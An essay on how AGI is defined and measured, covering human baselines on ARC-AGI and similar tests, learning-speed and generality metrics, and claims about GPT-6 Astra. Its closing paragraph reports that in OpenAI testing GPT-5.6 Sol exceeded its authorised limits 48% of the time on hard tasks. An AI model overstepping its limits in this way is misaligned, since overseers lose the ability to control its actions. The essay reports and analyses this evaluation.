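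| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (out of 100)** | **27** | **57** |

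These scores are from 2025, and companies have released stronger models since, so 57% no longer reflects the best AI. The uneven profile matters more than the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a 2026 paper that compares definitions of AGI, takes the standard of a well-educated adult to require parity across the whole profile, and so concludes that the systems Hendrycks and colleagues tested fail it. Chen and colleagues ask only for sufficient breadth and depth, so they could accept every number in the table and still say that AGI has arrived.

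Well-educated adults might not meet the standard themselves. The sample questions ask for the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Plenty of graduates would get both wrong, and many have forgotten their calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" individual who has mastered all the tested dimensions, which is more than a degree requires. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* criticizes earlier efforts, including this test, for lacking robust comparisons with people. If typical graduates scored 80%, a machine that scored 85% would beat most of them and still fall short of the definition.

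The tests also assume schooling in English, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. The Yandruwandha people who fed Burke and Wills in 1861 would have scored close to zero on reading, writing and algebra. If all humans have general intelligence, they had it too. So a low score on a test like this, which may reflect a lack of schooling, can't by itself show that a mind lacks general intelligence.

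Equal weighting causes another problem. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on storing new memories. Its speed still earns it 9 points out of 100, but he doubts that a system unable to retain anything new can be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total is a plain average, so any strength can make up for any weakness. Multiplying the ten scores together would give GPT-5 a total of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

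Human amnesia is an awkward case for the view that general intelligence requires memory. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could hardly form new memories of facts or events, yet he scored above average on an intelligence test. David Duffy, commenting at Daily Nous, compares LLMs to patients with such deficits and doesn't think the deficits stop anyone from being generally intelligent. Molaison had 27 years of ordinary learning before the operation, but an LLM also learns a great deal before anyone uses it, so his earlier learning doesn't obviously distinguish him from an LLM.

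### Average at everything

In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed levels of AGI that compare a system with *skilled* adults, so they would judge its English writing only against people who are literate and fluent in English. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists the thresholds as the 50th percentile of skilled adults for a "competent" system, the 90th for an "expert" and the 99th for a "virtuoso". The level below "competent" is "emerging" AGI, which is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, and Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT there. Scientific American notes that Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks to use, how many of them make a system general, or how to establish the human level of skill.

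*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a 2026 paper by Morris and others at Google DeepMind, partly specifies which humans and which tasks to use. It divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The results would show, for each faculty, what percentage of these people the system outperforms.

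They write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but not of whole people. Suppose scores on the ten faculties follow the usual bell curve and every pair of them correlates at 0.5, a fairly strong version of the pattern Spearman found. Then only one person in 11 is above the median on all ten, and the same share is below it on all ten. (If the faculties were unrelated, each figure would be one in 1,024.) A system exactly at the median on every faculty would therefore match only one person in 11 on all ten. Another one in 11 would beat it on all ten, and the remaining nine would each be better at some things and worse at others.

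To be sure of matching at least half the sample on all ten faculties, a system would need to reach about the 95th percentile on each. At most 5% of people would then beat it on any given faculty, so at most 50% would beat it on at least one of the ten.

Being average at everything is therefore unusual, and it isn't what we normally mean by an average person. On any ordinary view, someone could have general intelligence and be in the bottom quarter for attention. A standard that requires the median on all ten faculties would exclude most of the human sample used to set it. Chen and colleagues make the same objection to requiring Curie's chemistry and Einstein's physics together.

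The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, sets a much higher standard. Its 2026 survey on AI timelines counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. No human meets this standard, because nobody is better at law, accounting, translation and programming than 90% of the professionals in each field, let alone in every other such occupation.

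| Standard | Would an individual person meet it? |
|---|---|
| Enough breadth and depth, judged by clear cases (Chen and colleagues) | Nearly everyone would |
| Median or better on all ten faculties (one of Google DeepMind's example profiles) | Perhaps one adult in 11 |
| Full marks on ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Some well-educated adults might |
| Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation (Forecasting Research Institute) | Nobody |

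The last standard is useful for asking when AI might replace most office workers, because an employer can already hire a good lawyer and a good accountant separately. It is a poor test of whether a machine has what an individual person has. Two people may agree about every existing system, yet one says that AGI is decades away and the other says that it is here, because they are using different rows of this table.

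### One person or a panel?

The same problem arises within a single test. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles from ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 people on computers in a conference room, in 90-minute sessions. They paid each person $115–150 for attending, plus $5 for every puzzle solved.

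At the launch, ARC Prize (2025) gave two human scores. The average test-taker got 60%, while the "human panel" got 100% because at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. A system that scored 95% would be well above the average test-taker but below the panel, so it would be accurate to report either that AI had surpassed humans or that it hadn't.

The panel's 100% score was guaranteed, because Chollet and colleagues discarded any puzzle that fewer than two people had solved at least in part. A panel would have scored close to 100% even if they had kept every puzzle. If nine people try each puzzle and each has a 53% chance of solving it, at least two will succeed on about 99% of the puzzles. Pooling results raises machine scores too. In a 2020 competition on the first version of the test, the best program solved 20% of the puzzles, but 49% were solved by at least one program.

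The average is also uncertain, because it depends on which attempts go into it.

| What counts | Human result |
|---|---|
| Puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% |
| Successful attempts, aggregated by puzzle | 75% |
| Successful attempts at individual test grids after selection | 66% |
| Successful attempts at all test grids, including those later discarded | 62% |
| Average test-taker in the launch table | 60% |
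| Average on the 120 puzzles used to score AI, as estimated in a LessWrong post | 53% or less |

The last estimate comes from *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, whose author divided the number of people who solved each scored puzzle (4.8 on average) by the nine or ten who tried it. The author also noticed that the panel's score replaced an individual's. On the first version of the test, ARC Prize listed humans at 98%, the score of a real person who had tried all 100 private puzzles. As far as the author knows, nobody has scored 100% on the 120 puzzles of the second version.

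People may be better at these puzzles than the averages suggest. Chollet and colleagues counted any look at a puzzle longer than five seconds as an attempt, so a person who looked briefly and moved on was counted as failing. The LessWrong author adds that people paid $5 per solution, with only 90 minutes to work, do best to skip the hard puzzles. Some puzzles may also have more than one reasonable answer, which would lower even a perfect solver's score.

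AI scores have passed the human average. In March 2025, ARC Prize estimated the best system's score at about 4%. The LessWrong post later reported 52.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 85% for Google's Gemini Deep Think. Gemini's score is far above every human average but below the panel's score.

In ARC-AGI-3, the next version of ARC Prize's test, the player has to discover the rules of an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people from the general population. People can again solve "100%" of the games, in the sense that at least two people finished each one. But on the 25 public games, people finished the game in only 145 of 342 plays (42%). Everyone who tried one particular game finished it, while only two of the 14 people who tried another did.

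The test also compares how many actions people and machines need. At first the human baseline was the second-best player, but one lucky early choice could decide who that was, so ARC Prize switched to the median player on each level. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, this median includes only players who completed the level. It therefore represents the typical successful player, who is better than the typical player. In September 2026 ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels.

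That result came from a setup that preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. The same model scored 99.9% with that setup and 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard one. Whether Astra has reached the human level on this test therefore depends on which setup we use and which people we compare it with.

### Giving both sides the same test

The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks researchers examine the machine's side of these comparisons much more critically than the human side. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he warns against *anthropofabulation*, his name for scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of what humans can do. Readers who take the panel's 100% for one person's score risk making this mistake.

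People make the mistake more easily when nobody has measured the human side. One commenter at Daily Nous bet that a philosophy professor could say roughly where her answers were likely to be wrong, whereas an LLM's errors are completely unpredictable. The commenter may be right, but this is a guess about professors. To test it, someone would have to record the professors' confidence and check their answers too.

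A bad score can also mislead. Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, the knowledge that underlies an ability, from *performance*, what someone does on a given occasion. A tired accountant who adds up a column wrongly still knows how to add. Chaz Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* applies this distinction to machines. Some image-recognition programs confidently label patterns that look like static to us as, for example, a robin or a school bus. In 2019 Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou showed people such patterns and asked them to guess which label a machine had given. People usually guessed correctly, which is evidence against concluding from the labels that the programs see nothing as we do. Part of the original difference arose because the machine had to choose an object from a list and could not answer "static".

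*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) extends the distinction to LLMs, and an experiment on grammar shows why it matters for them. Researchers had reported that language models did worse than people on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. In 2022, Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that the people had received instructions and training with feedback, while the models had received neither. When he put a few examples before the test sentences, a large model did better than the people had.

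The distinction could excuse any failure, since a machine's defenders can always say that it had the competence but the test didn't bring it out. They should give some evidence for this, as Lampinen did when he changed the conditions and the errors largely disappeared. Claims about people's competence need evidence too. *H-ARC* (2024) reports that for 98.8% of the puzzles in the first version of ARC, at least one of about ten people recruited online found the answer, and takes this to show that human intelligence is in principle capable of solving them all. The result does show that each puzzle can be solved by someone. But Chen and colleagues' assumption is about individuals, and the person who solved one puzzle may have been unable to solve the next.

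A fair comparison also requires knowing who the people were. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined claims that language systems had overtaken people and found no real evidence for them, because many of the tests favoured the systems or made the comparison unfair. It added that, without properly run experiments, nobody could claim that people were still ahead either. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help with chemical and biological weapons, asks developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited, along with the test conditions and any differences between the human test and the machine's. Psychologists routinely report much of this, and they would not treat a score of 60% from unpaid volunteers as the same result as 60% from well-paid experts.

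Even when humans and AI systems are tested under identical conditions, researchers must still choose whether to compare their finished skills or how efficiently they learn. Critics of Chen and colleagues object that children learn from far fewer examples than LLMs do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. That is true of chess skill, but Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so on his definition the faster learner is more intelligent, other things being equal. The two comparisons can rank the same two minds in opposite orders, and "as intelligent as a human" could refer to either.

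### Does the body count?

Daniel Story objected at Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by human tasks and then call it bias to require a body. They argue that people would credit a disembodied alien with intelligence if it communicated by radio. Story replies that the alien might well be intelligent, but it couldn't control a body, and he counts that ability among the core cognitive abilities of humans. He thinks the alien would therefore lack general intelligence by their own definition.

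In the same discussion, Will Conner questioned whether requiring a body is anthropocentric. He knows of no serious expert who requires a *human* body, and many people are willing to call some molluscs intelligent. As he understands it, the requirement is that a mind must receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. He also noted that the examples of the alien and the brain in a vat make us think of *intelligence*, when the dispute is about *general* intelligence.

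Researchers differ widely in how much weight their tests give to the body. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version of the theory behind Hendrycks and colleagues' score lists 16 broad human abilities, and they left out six physical or sensory ones. They explain that they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and moving parts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* includes motor movements among the outputs a system might produce. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives sensory and motor ability half of its score for generality, so a system with perfect reasoning but no ability to sense or move would get at most 50%.

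The history of the term gives some support to Story's suspicion. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI then came to mean what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. If people drop tasks from the definition because machines fail at them, it's unsurprising that machines do well on the remaining tasks.

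Chen and colleagues wrote "almost all" cognitive tasks, so they could reply that movement is one of the exceptions. But whether it is a small exception depends on how one counts tasks. They could also reply that movement isn't *cognitive*. That works for the strength of an arm, but less well for catching a ball, which requires predicting where it will land. Hendrycks and colleagues don't fully separate movement from cognition either, since they test how quickly and accurately a system can move a mouse pointer.

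Their best reply is that humans are our example of general intelligence, but not every human ability is part of it. We can test whether an ability is essential by asking whether a person who lost it would still clearly have general intelligence. Stephen Hawking lost nearly all movement and still clearly had it, so motor control isn't essential. This answers the charge of inconsistency, because the definition starts with humans and the same test then applies to people and machines.

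But the test removes one ability at a time, and Hawking and Molaison each kept most of the others. Hawking couldn't move, but he could see, remember yesterday and decide for himself what to work on, and he had lived without serious disability until about the age of 21. Molaison couldn't form new memories of events, but he could walk and see. Their cases show that a mind can lack one of these abilities and still be generally intelligent, but we can't infer from them that a system is too if it lacks several and never had them.

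## How could AI systems be judged without a human standard?

Even if nobody has general intelligence, researchers could still find out whether this year's AI is better than last year's at some tasks without testing people. For example, when AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein, biologists can compare the prediction with the shape they have measured in the laboratory.

Conversation is harder to judge this way. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) contrasts systems like AlphaFold with LLMs, for which the right standard is far less clear. A protein's shape doesn't depend on what people think of the prediction, but a good answer to a question is usually one that helps the person who asked.

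Someone who denies that humans have general intelligence can still compare AI with people. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) likens the traditional view of human intelligence to the belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe. It suggests studying how human and artificial intelligence differ and complement each other, without arguing over which belongs at the centre. Astronomers no longer place the Earth at the centre, but they still say that Jupiter has the mass of 318 Earths, because the Earth is a convenient unit. A human score on a task can also be a convenient unit, but an AI system would need a separate number for each task because its abilities, unlike mass, are not a single quantity.

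### Judging a system by how fast it learns

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to replace AGI with a goal they call *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. It doesn't have to be good at these tasks already. They would judge a system by how quickly it learns new skills, because nobody could test an endless list of possible skills one by one.

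They accept that human performance can be a useful reference point early on, but they reject Chollet's view that researchers should benchmark progress against human intelligence. They argue that systems can overtake people without imitating them, for example by playing against themselves. Engineers can train a system this way, but they still need human results to know whether it has overtaken people. AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 purely from games against itself. People could tell it was superhuman because it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. SAI's definition also includes the words "exceed humans", so judging whether a system meets it requires measuring human performance.

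Taken literally, the definition is also impossible to meet. Many people play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can get better results than they do. Goldfeder and colleagues insist that a goal must be achievable, and this one isn't if it covers *any* task humans can do. In their summary they require only that a system can exceed people at anything *important*. This avoids the problem, but someone must then decide what is important.

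They face the same decision about tasks that humans can't do. They require these tasks to have "utility", to rule out an infinite number of useless ones, but they don't define the term. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possible definitions and say that the choice makes little difference to their argument, but it makes a large difference to the results. If utility means economic value, learning to write advertisements might count for more than learning to comfort a bereaved child, and a public vote might reverse that. Either way, people choose the tasks according to human interests, which is a sensible way to set a goal for engineers but keeps humans in the standard.

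Speed of learning also has to be averaged over some set of tasks. Suppose two systems take the following times to reach the same level of skill:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Learning a card game | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| Learning to drive | 40 hours | 20 hours |
| Average for one card game and driving | 21 hours | **15 hours** |
| Average for ten such card games and driving | **5.5 hours** | 10.9 hours |

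The weighting problem arises here too, because B learns faster on average if the test includes one card game, and A learns faster if it includes ten.

How fast a system learns also depends on whether speed is measured by time or by experience. In 2017 AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, overtook a leading chess program after four hours of training, but it played millions of games in those hours. At ten games a day, a person would need more than 270 years to play one million. AlphaZero therefore learned chess in much less time than any human, but it needed far more games. Chollet's definition takes experience into account. Goldfeder and colleagues also mention efficiency under realistic limits on resources, but they don't explain how to weigh it against speed.

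Goldfeder and colleagues recommend building one AI to fold proteins and another to fold laundry. A system with limited resources can usually do better at one task if it doesn't spend them on unrelated ones, and training on one task sometimes makes a system worse at another. These are good reasons to build specialised products, but a system with SAI must be able to *become* good at either job, so it needs a very broad ability to learn. Many people would call that general intelligence. They acknowledge that their idea is close to this sense of the term, but object to the word "general".

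### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would drop the usual sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They suggest calling an intelligence *familiar* to the extent that it resembles ours, and *strange* to the extent that it doesn't. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and they think AI is the strangest intelligence we have met so far. An intelligence can be familiar in how it behaves but strange in how it works. Turing's imitation game tests only whether a machine's conversation is familiar.

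These terms describe a resemblance and don't rank anyone. To judge a system, we would describe its profile, meaning which goals it can achieve and in which circumstances, and we wouldn't try to add everything up. A strange intelligence is likely to have an uneven profile, with superhuman abilities alongside mistakes that few people would make. Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw two rules for testing from this:

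1. One bizarre failure doesn't show that a system lacks broad ability.
2. One excellent score doesn't show that a system has broad ability.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel illustrate the first rule with image-recognition programs. Researchers can change a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program gives it an absurd label. Critics took this as proof that such programs had never learned what the pictures showed. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave a different explanation. They altered pictures so that, for instance, people still saw a dog but a neural network classified it as a cat, and they labelled that picture "cat". They then trained a new network entirely on pictures mislabelled in this way. It could recognise many unaltered pictures, so it must have learned real patterns that people don't notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the programs' errors to optical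 illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

The first rule also weakens one of LeCun's arguments. People lose at chess to a $30 gadget, but that is a single failure, so it can't show by itself that they lack broad ability.

The second rule matters because abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. Someone who passes a written exam on sailing has probably been in a boat, but if a chatbot passed the same exam, we would learn nothing about whether it could sail.

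*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* criticises popular talk of "alien intelligence" for avoiding the hard questions and going back to judging intelligence by behaviour alone. If two systems behave identically but one learned from far fewer examples, we might call that one more intelligent, and their behaviour alone can't explain why. A profile can partly meet this objection by recording how much training each skill required. Chilson and Schwitzgebel count the ability to learn as part of intelligence. But they define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, so a difference in how two systems work would matter to them only if it affected what the systems could achieve.

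### Applying the rules to GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back on the model as the point when AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* are very uneven.

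| Test | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build working attacks on software | 100% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 98% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Carry out realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Automate workflows with many steps | 41.4% |

Under the second rule, neither the scores at the top nor Astra's success at ARC Prize's games establishes broad ability. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls that success impressive but not proof of AGI. He wants to know how robust the ability is, and expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize also says that success at its games doesn't prove AGI, because the games are closed and follow fixed rules.

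By the first rule, the 41.4% doesn't show that Astra's abilities are narrow. The five scores together are better evidence than any one alone, and they indicate that Astra is useful for several kinds of work. But all five tests take place on a computer, so they don't measure how Astra would do at tasks done away from one.

The rules are harder to apply to a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one blogger's judgement, though he says most of the feedback he has seen is negative. If he is right, the weakness affects many tasks, because almost every job involves working out what somebody wants. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against drawing conclusions from one failure or a few, but they don't say how many would be enough.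 A weakness that keeps appearing in unrelated tasks is good evidence that a system's abilities are less broad than its best scores suggest.

We also can't conclude from the table that Astra is better at mathematics than at office work. Test designers decided how hard to make each test, and a test of simple office tasks might also have produced a score of 98%. To compare the scores, we would need to know how difficult the tasks were.

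### Equal scores, different spreads

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, build task difficulty into their measure and separate capability from generality. *Capability* is roughly how far up the scale of difficulty a system's successes would reach if they were all on the easiest tasks. *Generality* is how closely its actual successes match that pattern. A fully general system can do everything up to some level of difficulty, but it may not be very capable if that level is low.

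A test might have 50 mathematics tasks and 50 household repairs, spread evenly over ten levels of difficulty. System A would score 50 out of 100 if it solved everything in the bottom five levels and nothing above them. System B would get the same score by solving all the mathematics and none of the repairs.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues plot the proportion of tasks a system solves at each difficulty and define its capability, Ψ, as the area under the curve. If each level is one unit wide, A solves 100% of the tasks over five units, and B solves 50% over ten units, so both have a capability of 5. Next they take the average difficulty of the successes, *H*, and calculate the *spread*:

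*S* = √((2*H* − Ψ) × Ψ)

Generality is 1/*S*, where *S* is the spread. A's successes run from difficulty 0 to 5, so their average difficulty is 2.5 and A's spread is √((5 − 5) × 5) = 0. B's successes run from 0 to 10, so their average difficulty is 5 and B's spread is √((10 − 5) × 5) = 5.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in the bottom five levels | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Solved in the top five levels | 0 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
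| Total score | 50 | 50 |
| Capability | 5 | 5 |
| Average difficulty of successes | 2.5 | 5 |
| Spread | 0 | 5 |
| Generality | infinite | 0.2 |

The metric captures B's weakness at repairs without needing labels for which tasks are repairs, because B fails at easy tasks, such as changing a light bulb, while solving much harder ones. A simpler measure that rewarded even results would miss this and rate B as more general than A, because B solves exactly half the tasks at every level of difficulty, while A's results fall from perfect to very poor.

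The result depends on how we measure difficulty. Goldfeder and colleagues mention Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy, like walking, are often hard for computers, while chess is much easier for them. Suppose we rated the 100 tasks by how much computing they require, and all the mathematics were easier than all the repairs. The mathematics would fill the bottom five levels, so B would have a spread of 0. A solved half of each kind, and if its successes were scattered evenly over the new levels, its spread would be 5. Since changing the measure of difficulty can swap the two systems' results, measuring it by how many people fail at a task brings back the human standard.

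Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer to measure difficulty by features of the task itself where they can. In one experiment, 48 people and 12 computer programs tried to work out how series of letters continued, and the researchers calculated the difficulty of each series from the computing resources needed to generate it. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series that suited them and failed on simple ones with a different kind of pattern.

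Across their experiments, humans tended to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. A denier can accept this, because it only compares them on the tasks tested. One version of the metric runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means that a system does equally well at every difficulty. Programs at the 2005 World Computer Chess Championship averaged 0.73, with stronger opponents counting as more difficult tasks, while 496 people solving mazes averaged 0.31. These figures don't show that chess programs are more general than people, because they measure generality only within chess and within mazes. To measure the generality of a whole mind, someone would have to choose a much wider range of tasks and put them all on one scale of difficulty.

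### What happens to claims about AGI

The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced the arrival of AGI in October 2023, and Chen and colleagues did in February 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI had arrived, and later called Astra AGI as well.

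If AGI means general intelligence in a machine and the denial is true, all these announcements are false. But they would be false even if a machine could do every job on Earth, so we can't infer from this how capable current systems are. Reassuring people that AGI will never arrive would also be misleading, because they might conclude that a machine that can do every job will never arrive either.

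Some definitions of AGI don't assume that humans have general intelligence. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Goldfeder and colleagues object that a system could meet this definition without being general. They are right, but whether machines can do most paid work is still an important question, and we can answer it without deciding whether humans have general intelligence.

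Each way of judging AI replaces the claim that AGI has arrived with something more specific. These invented examples show what the new claims and forecasts might look like:

| Method | Instead of "AGI has arrived" | Instead of "AGI will arrive by 2030" |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of learning | It can learn bookkeeping in a week | By 2030 it will need only a day |
| Profile | It can prove new theorems but can't run an office | By 2030 it will be able to run an office |
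| Generality metric | It can do nearly every task on this list that takes an expert an hour | By 2030 it will do nearly every one that takes a week |

The new forecasts are easier to check, and some existing ones already have this form. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey describes AGI by how well a system performs in various occupations, so its forecasts would mean the same without the term. If a survey only asked when AGI would arrive, the answers would be hard to interpret, because a denier would say "never" even if they expected machines to take over most jobs next year.

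The usual forecasts may also lead people to look for the wrong warning signs. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose view Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss, objects to the idea that AI must become like us before it can surpass us. Chatbots already have some superhuman skills, and she says engineers would have to "dumb down" those skills to make a system that matched a normal human. People who wait for a human-like machine before preparing for a more powerful one may therefore wait too long.

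Policies that use the term "AGI" need to define it carefully. If a law banned AGI without defining it, a company could argue that general intelligence is impossible and so its product can't have it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building AGI, describes it as a combination of autonomy, broad scope and competence, each at or above the level of the most capable humans. It says that such systems could replace people wholesale. Someone who doesn't think humans have general intelligence can share this worry. Human performance is the right standard here, because the question is whether machines can take over what humans do.

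Other risks don't depend on how broad a system's abilities are. According to Business Standard, OpenAI says Astra is its first model to cross the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems and build working attacks largely by itself. In testing, it found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI has restricted the most dangerous of these abilities to a small group of vetted users, and a system that had only these abilities would need the same restrictions.

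The two testing rules also apply to safety. OpenAI tested whether its models would exceed their authorised limits when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. By the second rule, Astra's excellent score can't show that it will stay within its limits elsewhere, and the score is even weaker evidence about later models. Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned its planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.
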